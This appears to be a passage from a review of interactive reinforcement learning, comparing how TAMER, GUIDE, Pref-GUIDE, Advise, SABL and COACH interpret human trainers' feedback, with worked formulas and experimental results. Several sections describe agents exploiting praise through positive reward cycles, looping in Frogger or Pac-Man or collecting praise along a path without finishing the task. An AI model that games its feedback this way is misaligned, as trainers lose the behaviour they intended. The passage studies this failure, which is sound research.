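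Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, so they wanted a learning algorithm that could follow a changing target. But the algorithm follows the change only for the actions the agent takes. Its predictions for other actions stay as they were when the trainer was more generous. A trainer who keeps praising a good action, but less, can therefore undo the training, because the prediction for that action may fall below the predictions for the alternatives. A trainer who stops responding does no damage, since the agent ignores silence.

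### Learning from the screen

A linear model needs a designer to choose suitable features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network in *Deep TAMER* so that an agent could learn from images. They tested the agent on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can then make it spin once. Deep reinforcement-learning agents had scored 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

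A network that learns from raw images usually needs far more examples than a person can provide. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network in advance, without a trainer, to compress two frames of the game (51,200 numbers) into 100 numbers. The feedback then only had to train a small network on top. The agent also stored every signal with the recent actions it might refer to, and kept learning from this store between signals.

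They changed how the agent learns from a late signal, too. TAMER compares the signal with a weighted sum of predictions, so if two actions with equal credit have predictions of 2 and 0, a signal of +1 matches the average and nothing changes. Deep TAMER compares the signal with each prediction separately:

loss = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here w is the probability that the signal was about that action. In the same example, the prediction of 2 would fall and the prediction of 0 would rise. Warnell and colleagues thought this change better reflected how people use feedback, but did not test it on its own.

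Nine people each played two games of bowling, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 signals. The average agent overtook the average trainer after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that bowled better than they did. Agents trained by nine other people with the original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images.

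A side experiment on delay gave the most informative result for TAMER's central claim. Warnell and colleagues had assumed that any delay from about 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and the trainer's feedback was equally likely. When they tried a distribution suggested by Knox and Stone, which puts only about 1% of the credit on actions more than 2 seconds old, the agents did worse. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

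So these trainers were often reporting a result they had already seen rather than predicting one. The agent had to connect the result with the action that caused it, which is the problem TAMER was supposed to avoid. A wide window is enough when the result arrives within four seconds, but if an agent's mistakes took an hour to show, its trainer would have to predict their effects.

### A robot that needs foresight

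Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *APPLE*, assume that a person supervising a robot considers future consequences as well as current results. Their wheeled robot steers itself with a conventional navigation program, and the learning agent only chooses the program's settings, such as its maximum speed. They use the assumption to justify having the agent, like TAMER, choose whatever has the highest predicted feedback.

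Their simulations replaced the trainer with an automatic score that didn't account for later consequences. The score was based on the robot's speed along the planned path, so it encouraged driving fast towards a narrow exit, where a person would want the robot to slow down. Even so, the trained agents navigated better than the default settings in 50 test environments. Three levels of feedback worked clearly better than two, and finer scales mostly added little.

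In the physical test, one of the researchers followed the robot through an obstacle course for about 30 minutes and pressed a button when it drove badly. The agent counted silence as praise, the opposite of TAMER's rule. Afterwards, the robot averaged 75 seconds on the course, compared with 143 with the default settings, and 84 seconds on an unfamiliar course, compared with 151. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the trainer knew the system well. The agent had only five groups of settings to choose from, four of which came from an earlier method in which people took control of the robot when it got into trouble. Wang and colleagues found that the agent typically could not learn without reasonably good options to start with.

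### Continuous feedback

Pressing a key for "good" or "bad" distracts the trainer and conveys little about how good or bad an action was. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) instead asked trainers to hover a mouse over a scale, which gave the agent a score at every step. They replaced the delay distribution with a fixed shift of 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games, in which the agent had to find treasure or catch an opponent.

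GUIDE does not use TAMER's interpretation of the trainer's signal. It adds the trainer's score to the game's own reward and maximises the discounted sum, with γ = 0.99. This need not create a positive reward cycle. In the treasure game, the agent loses 1 point per step and the trainer's score ranges from −1 to 1, so even constant full praise only cancels the step penalty, while reaching the treasure earns 10 points.

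Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithms each trained agents for 10 minutes per game. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the scores they gave, then replaced them as the trainer for another 10 minutes. In the maze games, the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests produced agents with success rates up to 30 percent higher than those of an agent that learned from the game's reward alone, and 50 percent higher than those of an improved version of Deep TAMER. All the methods did about equally well at bowling.

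The comparison with Deep TAMER does not settle which interpretation of feedback is better, because only GUIDE's agents also received the game's reward. It does show that trainers differ a great deal. Those who scored higher on the cognitive tests trained better agents, and tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. (The article gives the correlation as 7.522, which is impossible, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.)

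Recent work looks for feedback that takes the trainer less effort to give. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that "good or bad" ratings are quick to give, but that an agent needs more of them because each carries less information. Some researchers measure the brain's involuntary response to seeing an error. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that these signals helped a seven-joint robot arm learn to reach past obstacles faster than it did when rewarded only for success. But people have no time to deliberate before an involuntary reaction, so it seems less likely than a considered rating to reflect long-run effects.

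Other developers replace the person with AI models. In *ComputerSD* (2026), a strong model scores and comments on each step an agent takes in operating a computer, and a smaller model learns to imitate these judgements. The developers then freeze the smaller model and use it to give feedback in real time. Freezing it keeps its standards from drifting during training, but also prevents it from adapting when a person changes their mind. Such adaptation was one of the benefits Knox and Stone hoped for.

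### Scores that drift

A finer scale gives people more room to be inconsistent. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues collected ratings of a robot task from two groups of online workers. When rating the same behaviour again, those who used a numerical scale were less consistent than those who could only choose between good and bad. The numerical ratings still helped the robot learn when the algorithm handled them properly.

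Some of the inconsistency is drift, a gradual change in the standard itself. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that users of *Chatbot Arena*, a website where people judge the answers of AI models, judged unchanged models more and more harshly from 2023 to 2024, and that individual users became harsher too. The change was in their absolute judgements, not in their comparisons between models. Standards can also loosen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two rounds, and their average rating of an unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. The AI-generated ideas in the second round had seemed 0.29 points better than those in the first, but this improvement disappeared after the researchers allowed for the drift. Neither study involved training an agent in real time, but both suggest that the same number may mean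 different things early and late in a session.

Comparisons offer a way around this. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, had a teacher score whole episodes from 0 to 10 and turned the scores into preferences between pairs of episodes. The agent treats the higher-scored episode as better, with a confidence that rises from about 94% for a gap of one point to 99.5% for a gap of eight. The method compares episodes from the whole of training, so it depends on the teacher scoring consistently. To help with this, the interface shows similar earlier episodes and lets the teacher correct old scores.

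In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) instead compare only scores given at nearly the same time. They reanalysed the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and found that nearly identical clips received very different scores at different points in a session. They suspect that trainers rewarded exploration at first and later expected the agent to head for the goal. The clips do not prove this, since lapses of attention would also produce inconsistent scores.

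Suppose a trainer gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still early on, and later gives −0.1 for exploring and 0.7 for heading towards the treasure. A model fitted to the raw scores would give exploring about 0.25, barely more than standing still. Comparisons within each period show much more clearly that exploring is better than standing still and that heading for the treasure is better than exploring.

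Pref-GUIDE takes 10 consecutive clips, covering about 5 seconds of feedback, and compares every pair, for 45 comparisons. If the trainer's scores for two clips differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then trains a reward model to match these comparisons, and the agent learns from this model after the trainer has left. When Ji and Chen compared clips from the whole session, or did not allow ties, the agents did worse.

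With feedback from the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure game, because comparing a careless trainer's scores with one another does not make the scores more reliable. Ji and Chen therefore also had the 50 trainers' reward models vote on each pair of clips, and trained new models on the share of votes. This version did best in every game with either group of trainers. In both maze games it also beat a detailed reward function that experts had written.

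Voting works here because all the trainers wanted the same thing, an agent that finds the treasure or catches its opponent. Knox and Stone also wanted people to be able to teach an agent the behaviour they personally prefer, but a trainer with unusual preferences would be outvoted.

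## The trainer's signal as a label on the right action

Scores can drift because they have a size. On a third interpretation, the size of the trainer's signal carries no information. "Good" means "this is what I want done here", and "bad" means "this is not". Each signal is evidence about the target policy, and the agent uses it to infer which action the trainer wants in each state, rather than adding the signals up like rewards or averaging them into a rating.

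When praise is treated as a label on the right action, weaker praise still adds evidence that the action is right. This prevents the failure seen with TAMER, where the agent gave up a right action because the trainer praised it less than before.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) points out that when feedback is treated as a label on the right action, one action can be more likely than another to be correct, but not more correct. A trainer therefore cannot tell a robot that hitting a person is worse than hitting a wall. A designer could treat a stronger signal as a more certain one, but a trainer who presses a key repeatedly may only be frustrated. Loftin and colleagues' agents counted only the last signal after each action, which let trainers correct their mistakes.

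One argument for labels is that they require less work from the trainer. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, consider a task where only the final result matters. If the agent adds up its feedback, the trainer has to keep track of a great deal to make the total the same for every route to that result. In dancing, by contrast, the steps matter and the final position may not, so the trainer almost by definition wants to comment on each step.

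### Counting labels

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, turned this interpretation into an algorithm called Advise. They assume that the trainer knows the right action but that each label is correct only with probability C, independently of the others.

Suppose an action has received p "right" labels and n "wrong" ones. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is C^p × (1 − C)^n. If it is not, the probability is (1 − C)^p × C^n. Before any feedback, the agent considers both possibilities equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the action is right is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by C^n × (1 − C)^n leaves only the difference between the counts, Δ = p − n:

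P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a lead of one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, and a lead of three gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985. Only the lead matters, so ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones give the same probability as three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. With C = 0.55, the agent would need a lead of 21 to be as sure as it is with a lead of three at C = 0.8. With C = 0.5, it learns nothing from the labels.

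This formula allows several actions in a state to be right. If the trainer has exactly one in mind, labels on the other actions count too, and the probability of action a is proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

For the dog on tile 2, two "right" labels for stepping forward and one "wrong" label for stepping back also give a probability of 0.985 that stepping forward is right, because a "wrong" label for one of the two actions counts as a "right" label for the other.

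Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for an agent that also receives an ordinary reward, such as points in a game. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value instead of a single estimate. It estimates the probability that each action is best by drawing from these distributions many times and counting how often that action comes out highest. It then multiplies this probability by the probability from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the dog's own experience gives stepping forward a 0.3 chance of being best, and one label gives it 0.8. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for forward and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for back, so the dog goes forward with probability 0.63. With a lead of three labels, this rises to 0.96. An agent with no other reward has no such experience to use, so it follows the labels alone.

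### Sparse and unreliable labels

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They simulated the trainer with a program that had the right action for every state, so they could control how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct. They compared Advise with methods that turn each label into a number. Reward shaping adds this number to the game's reward, while action biasing adds it to the action values when the agent chooses a move.

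The table gives each method's improvement over an agent without a trainer during the first 300 games, for Pac-Man and then Frogger. Zero means no improvement, and 1 is the largest possible improvement.

| Labels | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| On 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.03 |
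| On 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.05 |
| On every action, 55% correct | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −0.47, 0.00 |

Advise did best in six of the eight cases and never did much worse than an agent without a trainer. When the labels were barely better than chance, it largely ignored them, while the other methods sometimes seriously hurt performance. Reward shaping also suffered from positive reward cycles. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in an endless loop if each label was worth more than one point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost arrived.

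Griffith and colleagues gave Advise an advantage in the comparison by supplying the true value of C, while they tuned the other methods for perfect labels and kept those settings throughout. When they set Advise's estimate of C to 0.55 and the true value was 0.8, the labels hardly helped. An estimate of 1.0 worked well in these games, though they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. C depends only on the trainer, whereas the other methods' settings also depend on the task. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference.

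Cederborg and colleagues then tried Advise with people. Twenty-six volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. An agent used their labels while it learned over 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7. It averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher. All the agents would have mastered these boards eventually, so the labels mainly sped up learning.

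To the researchers' surprise, the volunteers also did better than a simulated teacher, whose labels on the same moves led to averages of 444 and 372. The simulated teacher's labels were based on one way to win, so it marked moves from other winning strategies as bad. The volunteers probably accepted moves from several strategies. If so, an agent that assumes each state has only one right action may fail to use some of what people know.

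### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Advise ignores silence, as TAMER does, while the robot in *APPLE* counted it as praise. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, argue that what silence means depends on the trainer. Many dog trainers give treats freely and seldom punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If a trainer only punished, the dog could infer from silence that it had acted correctly.

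Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, says nothing about an action that seems right with probability μ₊, and says nothing about one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

P(silence | action is right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | action is wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

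If a trainer mostly rewards, with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence follows a right action with probability 0.14 and a wrong one with probability 0.86. For an agent that thought an action equally likely to be right or wrong, silence would lower the estimated probability that it was right from 0.5 to 0.14. If the trainer mostly punishes, with μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.1, silence raises that estimate to 0.86. If μ₊ and μ₋ are both 0.1, silence is uninformative. An explicit reward or punishment has the same effect whatever the values of μ₊ and μ₋, and the agent updates on it as in Advise with C = 1 − ε.

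Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers, many of them from dog-training forums, to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats from a field. The rats came from 12 points around the edge, and the dog could run in four directions. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded right actions and usually gave no response to wrong ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both, in 6 the trainer mostly punished, and in 3 the trainer hardly responded at all.

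In the first study, the dog learned the correct response to every rat in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for a method similar to TAMER and 19% for one similar to Cobot's, which counted silence as a reward of zero. This result supports treating signals as labels but is not evidence about silence, because the researchers set μ₊ and μ₋ to the same value.

A second study tested learning from silence with I-SABL, a version that estimates the trainer's habits during training. Once explicit labels have shown which actions are right in some situations, the agent can check whether silence in those situations tends to follow right or wrong actions. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The second study had a larger share of dog trainers, who tended to reward more than they punished, so there was more silence to learn from. Only 71 of 126 participants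 in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second completed a session, and those who gave up may have trained differently.

In simulations on a grid world with 192 possible tasks, SABL failed in most runs if it assumed that a trainer who mostly rewarded was one who mostly punished, or the reverse. I-SABL avoided this mistake. It needed about 15 explicit signals from a trainer who mostly punished, compared with 39 from one who responded to nearly everything, because it could treat the trainer's increasingly frequent silence as approval.

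A designer cannot safely assume that all trainers have the same feedback habits. When Loftin and colleagues later paid online workers to train similar agents, the workers usually responded to both right and wrong actions in 151 of 178 sessions with a dog and in 188 of 213 with a robot. The agent's appearance made little difference, although the researchers had expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than an object. The difference between the paid workers and the earlier volunteers was much larger.

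Telling trainers how the agent will interpret silence does not necessarily help. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These volunteers' labels became less useful, and the agent's averages fell to 447 and 371 points. They told the other half that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and the averages of 459 and 410 points were close to those without any instruction.

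The agent learned faster when it counted silence as "good", and this worked better than counting silence as "bad" even with volunteers who had been told that silence would mean "bad". But this does not show that people use silence to approve, because the moves in the videos were better than random. An agent that counted every move as good therefore also did better than one that counted every move as bad. A trainer who presses no key may still react in other ways, such as by frowning. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) investigates how robots could learn from such non-verbal behaviour together with explicit feedback.

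### Incentives and messages

Advise and SABL both assume that a trainer is trying to tell the agent which action is right. Many psychologists have assumed instead that people use reward and punishment to make some actions more worthwhile for the learner than others. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) calls these two views communication and reinforcement, and argues that feedback works better as communication.

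Their example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only for his praise, she has no reason to share when he leaves the room. If she takes the praise as information about what is worth doing, she can keep sharing after he leaves. She may also infer that related actions matter, such as making sure her friend enjoys the toy.

Reinforcement is also more work for the teacher, who has to foresee positive reward cycles and prevent them with punishment. Ho and colleagues suggest this helps explain why animals seldom use rewards to teach one another, even though they learn well from rewards in their surroundings.

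However, a message doesn't have to be a label. In this argument, the father uses praise to convey that sharing has value, which is closer to TAMER's interpretation than to Advise's. The argument is also about what would work well, not what people actually do.

### Training a dog to reach the house

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested how people teach. Their garden-path task uses a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should follow the path to the house at the top right, going up twice and then right twice. A garden covers the other four tiles.

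They compared reward-maximising learners with what they call action-signalling learners. An action-signalling learner considers every policy that the teacher might want, and after each signal f it updates the probability of each policy π*:

new P(π*) ∝ old P(π*) × P(f | s, a, π*)

The agent then takes the action with the most support among the policies, weighted by their probabilities. Feedback, f, ran from −1 to 1. In the later experiments with live learners, the last term was 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matched the policy. This is 0.88 for a treat, the strongest reward, 0.73 for mild praise and 0.5 for no response, so a treat is stronger evidence than praise, and no response is not evidence either way.

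The first set of experiments looked for positive reward cycles in people's feedback to single actions. Thirty-nine people each watched 24 different dogs, one step per dog, and responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. They then judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to no feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises.

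By these standards, 36 of the 39 "knowingly" created at least one cycle. Either they rewarded both steps of a move back and forth along the path, or they gave a longer loop a sequence of feedback that they themselves judged a dog would like. This measure does not depend on a discount factor or on the numbers assigned to the scale. But "knowingly" may overstate this, because nobody asked whether participants had noticed the loops. In their 2015 report of the experiment, Ho and colleagues found only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

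To test whether people might see a biscuit as an incentive but praise as a message, the researchers gave 40 new participants a scale with only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and 40 others a scale with only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 participants created cycles, compared with 35 in the second.

The second set tested whether the cycles would disappear as the dog improved. Each person taught a single dog over several days, but the researchers had programmed its progress in advance. On the last of eight days, the dog walked up the path and back to its starting tile through the garden. 24 of 37 participants still gave this loop a positive total, and the average was +0.67. In a longer version, the dog first did the task perfectly for seven days, and the average fell to +0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. People reduced their rewards as the dog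 improved, but they still rewarded correct steps along the path. This evidence is weaker than the first set's because the researchers tested only one loop, and its total was no longer clearly positive after enough good days.

In the third set, the learners responded to the feedback they received. The experiment had three versions, with 180 people in each. Each participant trained one of six learners, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling, for ten days of up to ten steps each. In the first version the dogs sometimes acted at random, and in the second they never did. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. All six learners had already learned the dog task from suitable feedback given by simulated teachers.

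People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as a signal about the right action consistently completed the task. Learners that maximised reward tended to collect praise along the path without finishing the task. Among these, the ones that could plan ahead did worse than the ones that learned by trial and error, because they were better at exploiting the feedback.

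Participants could have stopped this by giving smaller rewards for the steps along the path. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that participants did so more for reward-maximising learners than for action-signalling ones. In the first version, people gave slightly larger rewards to the dogs that planned ahead. In the second, they gave the reward-maximising dogs larger rewards for steps closer to the house. In the third, they gave the two kinds of learner feedback that did not detectably differ.

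Ten short days may be too few for someone to work out what is going wrong. In Knox and Stone's maze, the trainers of far-sighted frogs gave proportionally more punishment, but most still left a cycle in place. People may therefore notice that praise is not working without realising that the learner is collecting it.

These experiments are strong evidence that people do not naturally design incentives, but weaker evidence that they use feedback to label actions, because a myopic agent like TAMER can also learn from feedback that rewards right steps and punishes wrong ones. Ho and colleagues note that people would find it hard to use a shock to mean "correct", so the meaning of feedback seems to depend partly on rewards being pleasant and punishments unpleasant, rather than on convention alone.

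### Allowed or correct

Participants in the first experiment differed in what they evaluated, which the average feedback hides. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their patterns of feedback, 15 rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 responded to the kind of tile the dog stepped onto, rewarding steps onto the path even if the dog was walking away from the house and punishing steps into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. The 2015 analysis measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each of the two large groups, so the exact split depends on the method, but both analyses found the same two patterns.

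Most of the second group had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house. Or they may have expected it to recognise paths and gardens as types of place and apply what it learned on one tile to others.

Advise would misinterpret these trainers' labels, which accurately mark whether a step is allowed but not whether it leads toward the house. Suppose the dog on tile 2 gets three "right" labels for stepping forward and three for stepping back, because both steps keep it on the path. With C = 0.8, the formula that allows several right actions gives each step a 0.985 probability of being right, and the formula that allows only one gives each 0.5. Either way, the dog has no reason to prefer the house, and more feedback of the same kind would not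 help.

It is unclear how often this happens when people train a single dog that responds to them. The action-signalling learners in the third set usually reached the house, so their trainers must have given enough information about direction. Ho and colleagues did not group those trainers by type, and some may have given more specific feedback after watching the dog turn back at the door.

An agent could consider several feedback models and infer which one fits its trainer, much as I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means. But the models in I-SABL differ only in how often trainers respond to right and wrong actions. They all treat "good" as a comment on the action, so I-SABL would need another model to recognise a trainer who is commenting on the tile.

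## The trainer's signal as a comparison with current behaviour

The interpretations so far assume that the trainer's signal, whether a reward, a rating or a label, depends only on what the agent did and where. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues call such feedback models policy-independent. Feedback is policy-dependent if the signal for an action also changes with how the agent has been behaving. In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues tested which description fits people's feedback better.

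### The same step from three dogs

Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by an unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

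Each participant then trained the dog for three episodes, moving a slider after every step to give feedback from an electric shock (−50) to treats (+50). In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received, so all the participants judged the same first step and only the dog's history differed.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
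|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same action in the same state drew praise from one group and criticism from the other two. Tiredness could explain the earlier finding that trainers praise less as training goes on, but it cannot explain this result, because everyone judged the action at the same point in the session.

Participants in the experiment seem to have judged the dog's step partly against its past behaviour and partly against the route they wanted. If they had compared it only with past behaviour, a dog that went from good to alright should have drawn the harshest response, but the difference between the last two groups was not reliable and the means were in the opposite order. A dog that did what it always did should have drawn a response near zero, but it drew −18.3. The praise after bad behaviour varied a lot between participants,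 and its mean was only just significantly above zero in a one-sided test. The experiment is good evidence that a dog's history affects the feedback it gets, but it does not establish a formula for the effect.

### Why the advantage is a candidate

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), as a model of a trainer's feedback. Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 5 and 10, and acts optimally in every other state. The state value V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action.

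| What the agent does now | V | Advantage of the worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action has an advantage of +5 while the agent takes the worst action, and −5 once it takes the best. Praise for the best action also fades as the agent takes it more often. If the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 10p and the best action's advantage is 10(1 − p), which falls from 9 when p is 0.1 to 1 when p is 0.9.

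MacGlashan and colleagues connect these properties with strategies that animal trainers learn. Trainers reward a good action less as the animal adopts it, which saves them effort and removes the need for a clear end to training. They vary their response with the size of the improvement. They also reward a partial improvement at first but punish it later, which gives the learner a direction to move in even when it is far from the best behaviour.

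People's praise falls less than the advantage does as behaviour improves. Ho and colleagues programmed a dog to improve at a task. After it had done the task perfectly for seven days, people still rewarded its correct steps at about 0.43 on a scale up to 1, though the advantage of those steps would have been zero.

People's feedback to dogs that never finished the task is harder to reconcile with the advantage. Suppose a dog always turns back at the door. The programmer's reward is 1 for entering the house, so this dog never earns anything and V is 0 on every tile. Each step of its walk back and forth has an advantage of 0, and going in has an advantage of 1. Advantage feedback therefore cannot sustain a positive reward cycle, because it gives no reward for a loop once the loop is the agent's habit. Yet the people who trained Ho and colleagues' reward-maximising dogs kept praising steps along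 the path while the dogs failed to go in.

If trainers score each action by its advantage over what the agent usually does, some of the drift in their scores is information about the agent's progress. Ji and Chen treated the changing scores in their recordings as inconsistency to remove.

### From feedback to a change in policy

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this interpretation, is a policy-gradient method. Methods of this type describe the policy by a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and change them in the direction that increases the expected return, ρ. A standard result gives this direction, the gradient of ρ:

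∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in each of the numbers in θ, and d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counted for less. The agent cannot try every action in every state before each update. But it takes action a with probability π(a | s), so it can correct for this by dividing by that probability. The term for a single step is then

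[∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)] × Q(s, a)

and the average of these terms over the agent's own experience is the full gradient.

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1:

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) V(s) = V(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = V(s) × ∇1 = 0

The advantage can therefore take the place of Q. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates the advantage from rewards. COACH has no such function, because the trainer is the critic. If the trainer's feedback f equals the advantage, the agent can use it directly:

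θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The agent doesn't need a reward function, an estimate of V or Q, or a model that predicts the trainer's feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would improve it.

For the dog on tile 2, let θ be a single number and let the probability of stepping forward be p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The fraction ∇π / π is then 1 − p for stepping forward and −p for stepping back. Suppose α is 1 and θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5. If the dog steps forward and gets +1, θ rises by 0.5 and p rises to 0.62. If it steps back and gets −0.5, θ rises by 0.25 and p rises to 0.56.

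Even faint praise for stepping forward raises p, so COACH does not unlearn a correct action the way TAMER can. Silence has no effect, which suits a trainer who says nothing when the dog behaves as usual.

Averaged over the dog's two actions, the change in θ is

p(1 − p) × (feedback for forward − feedback for back)

The average direction of learning depends only on the difference between the two signals. A trainer who is too generous by the same amount for both actions does not change that direction, but single updates become more erratic because the dog gets praise for whichever action it takes. This basic version of COACH also responds only to the signal for the current action, so it creates no incentive to loop.

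### Three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with simple versions of TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises the discounted sum of rewards. The agent had to cross a grid of 40 cells while avoiding a row of bad ones. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and simulated trainer 99 times.

One trainer gave +5 at the goal, −1 in the bad cells and nothing elsewhere. Q-learning did well with this feedback. TAMER could fail, and COACH did poorly unless feedback also affected earlier actions. With that change, COACH learned reasonably well, but more slowly than Q-learning.

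The second trainer also gave +1 for every correct action. TAMER did slightly better than COACH with this feedback, and both learned the task. Q-learning failed because it avoided reaching the goal, which would have ended the feedback.

The third trainer gave the exact advantage under the agent's current policy, and COACH did best with it. Q-learning did badly for most of the training, and 14% of its runs were still doing badly after 100 episodes. TAMER's median run caught up with COACH after about 10 episodes, but 29% of its runs never improved.

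COACH thus worked with two different types of feedback, which is useful when nobody knows how a trainer will behave. The comparison with TAMER is less reliable, because the update rule that MacGlashan and colleagues give for their simplified TAMER adds each signal to the agent's stored number, whereas the original moves the number towards the signal.

### Late signals and a robot

To handle late signals, real-time COACH first assumes a fixed delay of d steps, and applies each signal to what the agent did d steps earlier. It then spreads the signal further back with an eligibility trace, e, a fading record of the agent's recent actions:

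e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

A signal affects only one action when λ = 0 and every action since the start equally when λ = 1. Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer's choice of signal can determine which trace the agent uses.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this version on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. The algorithm assumed that feedback came six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, after the action it referred to. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action one second further back counted for about a fifth as much. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action a minute further back still counted for more than 80% as much, which let the trainer reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

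The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. Three were responses to a pink ball: following it, approaching it when far and backing away when near, and backing away when near but turning away when far. For the fourth, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with the cylinder, and then put both in the room. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball, which the robot had already learned to follow, to lure the robot to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

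The same trainer also tried TAMER, which learned the three ball behaviours but neither of the other two. It tended to forget what it had learned earlier, so after training with the cylinder the robot drifted off course on its way to the ball. It also could not reinforce a long sequence, so the lure did not work.

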